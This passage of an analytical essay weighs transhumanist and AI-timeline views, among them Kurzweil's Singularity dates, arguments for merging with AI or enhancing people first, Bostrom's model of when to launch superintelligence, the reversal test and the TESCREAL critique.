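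Another problem with the third step is that it requires computing to become a billion times cheaper in roughly 15 years. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, and at that rate a billionfold improvement takes about 40 years. His method would therefore now give a date in the 2070s, but he told Science Friday that he was keeping 2045. The 2029 date doesn't depend on the third step, and it looks far more plausible than it did in 1999.

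For Vinge, the Singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil uses the word for people merging with AI by expanding their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud.

### Machines first, enhancement afterward

Kurzweil's two dates imply that machines will first reach human-level intelligence, in 2029, and then help make the merger with humans possible over the next 16 years.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reasons for expecting machine intelligence to outpace human enhancement. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. Engineers can also enlarge a computer and copy or edit its software, none of which is easy with a brain. Bostrom thought genetic selection was clearly feasible but slow, and that it would produce at best a weak form of superintelligence. He considered brain-computer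 interfaces an unlikely route, and expected better networks and organizations to bring gradual gains.

David Chalmers argued in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that a method for producing human-level intelligence leads to greater intelligence only if people can extend the method. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't make the next child far cleverer by trying harder. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may improve with more compute or better design. Iterated embryo selection would make reproduction somewhat extendible, though probably only for a few generations.

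These are good reasons to think AI will arrive first, but they don't show that it will then enhance anyone. Vinge wrote that superhuman machines would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil replies that machine intelligence will grow out of human civilization and so remain part of it. But an AI could learn from human writing everything that people want and still not care about it.

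### Merging to keep up

Elon Musk has said since before he founded Neuralink that people need to merge with AI or risk becoming something like its house cats. Sam Altman made a similar case in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*:

1. Superhuman AI will arrive unless civilization collapses first, and nobody can stop it for long.
2. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.
3. People who merge with AI are no longer a separate species, so merging is probably their best chance.

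The last step is the weakest, because a merged person would still compete with AI that had no human part, and the human part might only slow the machine part down. Vinge had suggested allowing teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played the first prominent match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an open event against teams that included grandmasters. For a while, such teams were stronger than a computer alone, but chess programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little or nothing.

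Connecting a brain to an AI doesn't improve the AI's aims, and if those aims are bad, the connection gives the AI access to the brain. Altman said that merging might just mean becoming close friends with a chatbot. Many people have arguably done that already, but it hasn't given them any control over what the chatbot's successor does.

Chalmers sees four possibilities for people in a world of vastly smarter machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He prefers integration, but expects biological brains to be too slow for it, so people would eventually have to move their minds onto computers.

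To judge whether anyone would survive this, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. Consciousness might vanish suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, fade while the person insists that nothing has changed, or stay, which he finds most plausible. If the person survives every small step, it seems they survive the whole process.

Small changes can add up to a large one, but Chalmers regards gradual replacement as the safest form of uploading. He is less sure about a scan that destroys the brain all at once. The most developed scanning method currently is of this destructive kind, since it involves cutting a preserved brain into slices.

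### Enhancing people before building AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can't yet control a superintelligence and that governments should ban its development worldwide. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has worked out how to make it safe.

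Their proposal has an advantage over merging, because it doesn't require anyone to keep pace with a machine that already exists. It also makes sense if controlling AI is mainly a very hard intellectual problem. But as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*, cleverer people might work on making AI more powerful instead of safer. Vinge's doubts about a competitive elite also apply, since higher intelligence wouldn't by itself make the geniuses trustworthy.

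Bostrom lists other ways a long ban could go wrong. Countries might cheat, or enforcement might require an oppressive global authority. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, making progress explosive once it ended.

### Intelligence as a property of groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of one giant mind that the other three positions tend to share. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have rediscovered alone. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy, but the system he worked in could manage it.

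Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI. In experiments on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found something like a debate in the models' reasoning, with different viewpoints questioning and correcting one another, although training had rewarded only correct answers. Encouraging this conversation made the models more accurate on hard problems. They therefore expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through billions of people and even more AI agents working in changing combinations. They want designers to put as much effort into institutions for these agents, with defined roles and checks on power, as into the agents themselves.

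The history is persuasive, but it doesn't show that people will remain important members of the group. Every earlier group included people because nothing else could do the thinking. Dozens of copies of Claude have already formalized a huge proof mostly by working with one another. The debate inside a reasoning model takes place in a single network, so it is equally good evidence that one machine can act as a group by itself. An intelligence explosion could also be just as sudden if a million cooperating agents caused it.

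### What each date leaves time for

If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and won't be ready to do research until the late 2040s at the earliest. The table compares this timeline with forecasts of AGI or a similar milestone.

| Year | Forecast | Age of the child |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probable according to Lifland and colleagues | Newborn |
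| 2029 | Kurzweil's human-level AI | 2 |
| 2033 | Metaculus, 50% chance of AGI | 6 |
| 2040 | Erdil's median for full automation | 13 |
| 2050 | LEAP experts' median for AGI, if it comes this century | 23 |

If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2029, people will have roughly the same brains and tools as they do now. Brain implants are still in trials, so merging with AI could mean little more than heavy use of AI assistants. By 2033, implants might be on sale to some patients, but healthy people would still need evidence of a benefit that no implant has yet shown. If AGI arrives in 2040, there would be time for new drugs or devices that work in adults, perhaps found with AI's help, but not for genetic selection.

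Even if AI does not overtake humans until 2050, genetic enhancement would probably have only a small effect by then. If about 9,000 children a year, a tenth of American IVF births, each gained seven IQ points, about 50 of them would score above 145 instead of 12, assuming their scores otherwise followed the usual distribution. The 38 additional exceptionally able people a year could be valuable, but they would just be starting their careers when AI overtook them.

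The LEAP experts' answers leave a 60% chance that their panel won't agree by 2050 that AGI exists. Someone who takes that figure seriously has a reasonable case for working on genetic enhancement now.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan doesn't depend on AGI being naturally far off, because the ban would delay it, but the ban would have to last for decades. A seven-point IQ gain wouldn't turn typical children into geniuses, so the plan would probably require iterated embryo selection. If lab-grown eggs took 15 years to develop, the rounds of selection took three more, and the children needed 20 years to grow up, the ban would have to hold until about 2065. A strong enhancement for adults would allow a much shorter ban, but none exists.

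Every date in the table is consistent with both the machines-first view and the view of Evans and colleagues. Evans and colleagues' view fits partly because it predicts so little about timing.

### Longer life as a reason to hurry

The date matters personally to many transhumanists. According to The Observer (1995), More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Kurzweil, who would turn 97 in 2045, told The New York Times at 76 that he hoped to reach the Singularity and live indefinitely (*Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*).

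Bostrom turns this hope into a calculation. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure aging and extend this to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. The huge assumed gain drives the result. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

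People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives these results:

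| Years a person expects to live without superintelligence | Risk at which they should stop waiting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 40 | 19% |
| 60 | 13% |

An elderly or very ill person who cares only about living longer should therefore accept a much greater risk than a young adult. If the risk started at 50%, the average person would do best to wait about nine years.

Bostrom's more detailed versions often favor reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. He warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

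Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, which is the model's largest omission. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and anyone who gives those lives much weight should accept far less risk. In the model, a small chance of living 1,400 years is also a fair exchange for a normal lifetime. Bostrom adjusts for this in later versions and acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left.

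His model also gives transhumanists a reason to wait. If doctors learned to slow aging without AGI, fewer people would die during a delay, so waiting decades for safer AI could become the better choice.

People who hope AGI will rescue them may also find an early date easier to believe. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on their collection of old predictions by checking whether forecasters tended to expect AI just before their own likely deaths, and found no sign that they did. Kurzweil's hopes are a reason to check his calculations, but the calculations could still be right.

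### The reversal test

In their 2006 paper *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to examine objections to enhancement. If someone thinks raising average intelligence would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it by the same amount would be good. Someone who says no must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, they may simply prefer whatever already exists.

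Some objectors do have an explanation, such as the risks of the change itself. Bostrom and Ord offer them a second test, in which a pollutant in the water is about to damage everyone's brain and doctors prevent the harm with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the pollutant disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the pollution unless they undo the treatment. Anyone who wouldn't undo it seems to accept that the higher level is better.

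The philosopher Jacob Nebel replied in 2015 that a preference for what exists isn't always a mistake. He drew on G. A. Cohen's view that people can have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a slightly better one. A parent, for example, wouldn't swap a child for a more talented one. Nebel's reply seems strong when enhancement would replace something people cherish, but weaker when it would let the same person remember more.

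Another difficulty is that parents might want cleverer children only to give them an advantage over other children. Raising everyone's intelligence equally would then achieve little. Bostrom and Ord can answer that intelligence also helps people make discoveries that benefit everyone.

The test is less useful against people who want to slow AI. Many of them would be happy for AI to be somewhat less capable than it is today, so they aren't defending the present level.

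### The charge of eugenic origins

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the pursuit of AGI inherits ideas from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism and five related movements, including rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres say these movements share members, funders and a belief that a superior intelligence will bring about utopia. They think this belief leads companies to neglect the harm AI does to marginalized people now. They also object that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and would prefer tools with defined purposes.

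Huxley was a committed eugenicist. His 1957 essay called for "quality of people, not mere quantity" and a policy to limit population growth. In an exchange reprinted in *The Extropian Creed*, Moravec accepted a comparison of people at the bottom of society to failed reptile species.

In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier form of the charge, objecting that it lumps together people who disagree and ignores transhumanism's left wing. Hughes's earlier IEET essay, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, describes strands ranging from libertarian to radical democratic, along with a neo-Nazi fringe. The charge also fits poorly with Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent rationalists, who wants to ban the technology that the bundle is supposed to promote. Defenders of enhancement also point out that the worst eugenic programs sterilized people by force, while most transhumanists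 want individuals to choose for themselves. That difference is important, but expensive embryo selection could still deepen inequality without coercion.

An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were both eugenicists, and scientists of every political view still use the statistical methods they developed. Similarly, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether or when a model will be able to do a bookkeeper's job. The history is more relevant to judgments of value, such as which abilities count as intelligence, whose children should have them, and whether people who score lower matter less. Those judgments can be built into a test or a polygenic score without anyone stating them, and readers who know their history are more likely to notice them.
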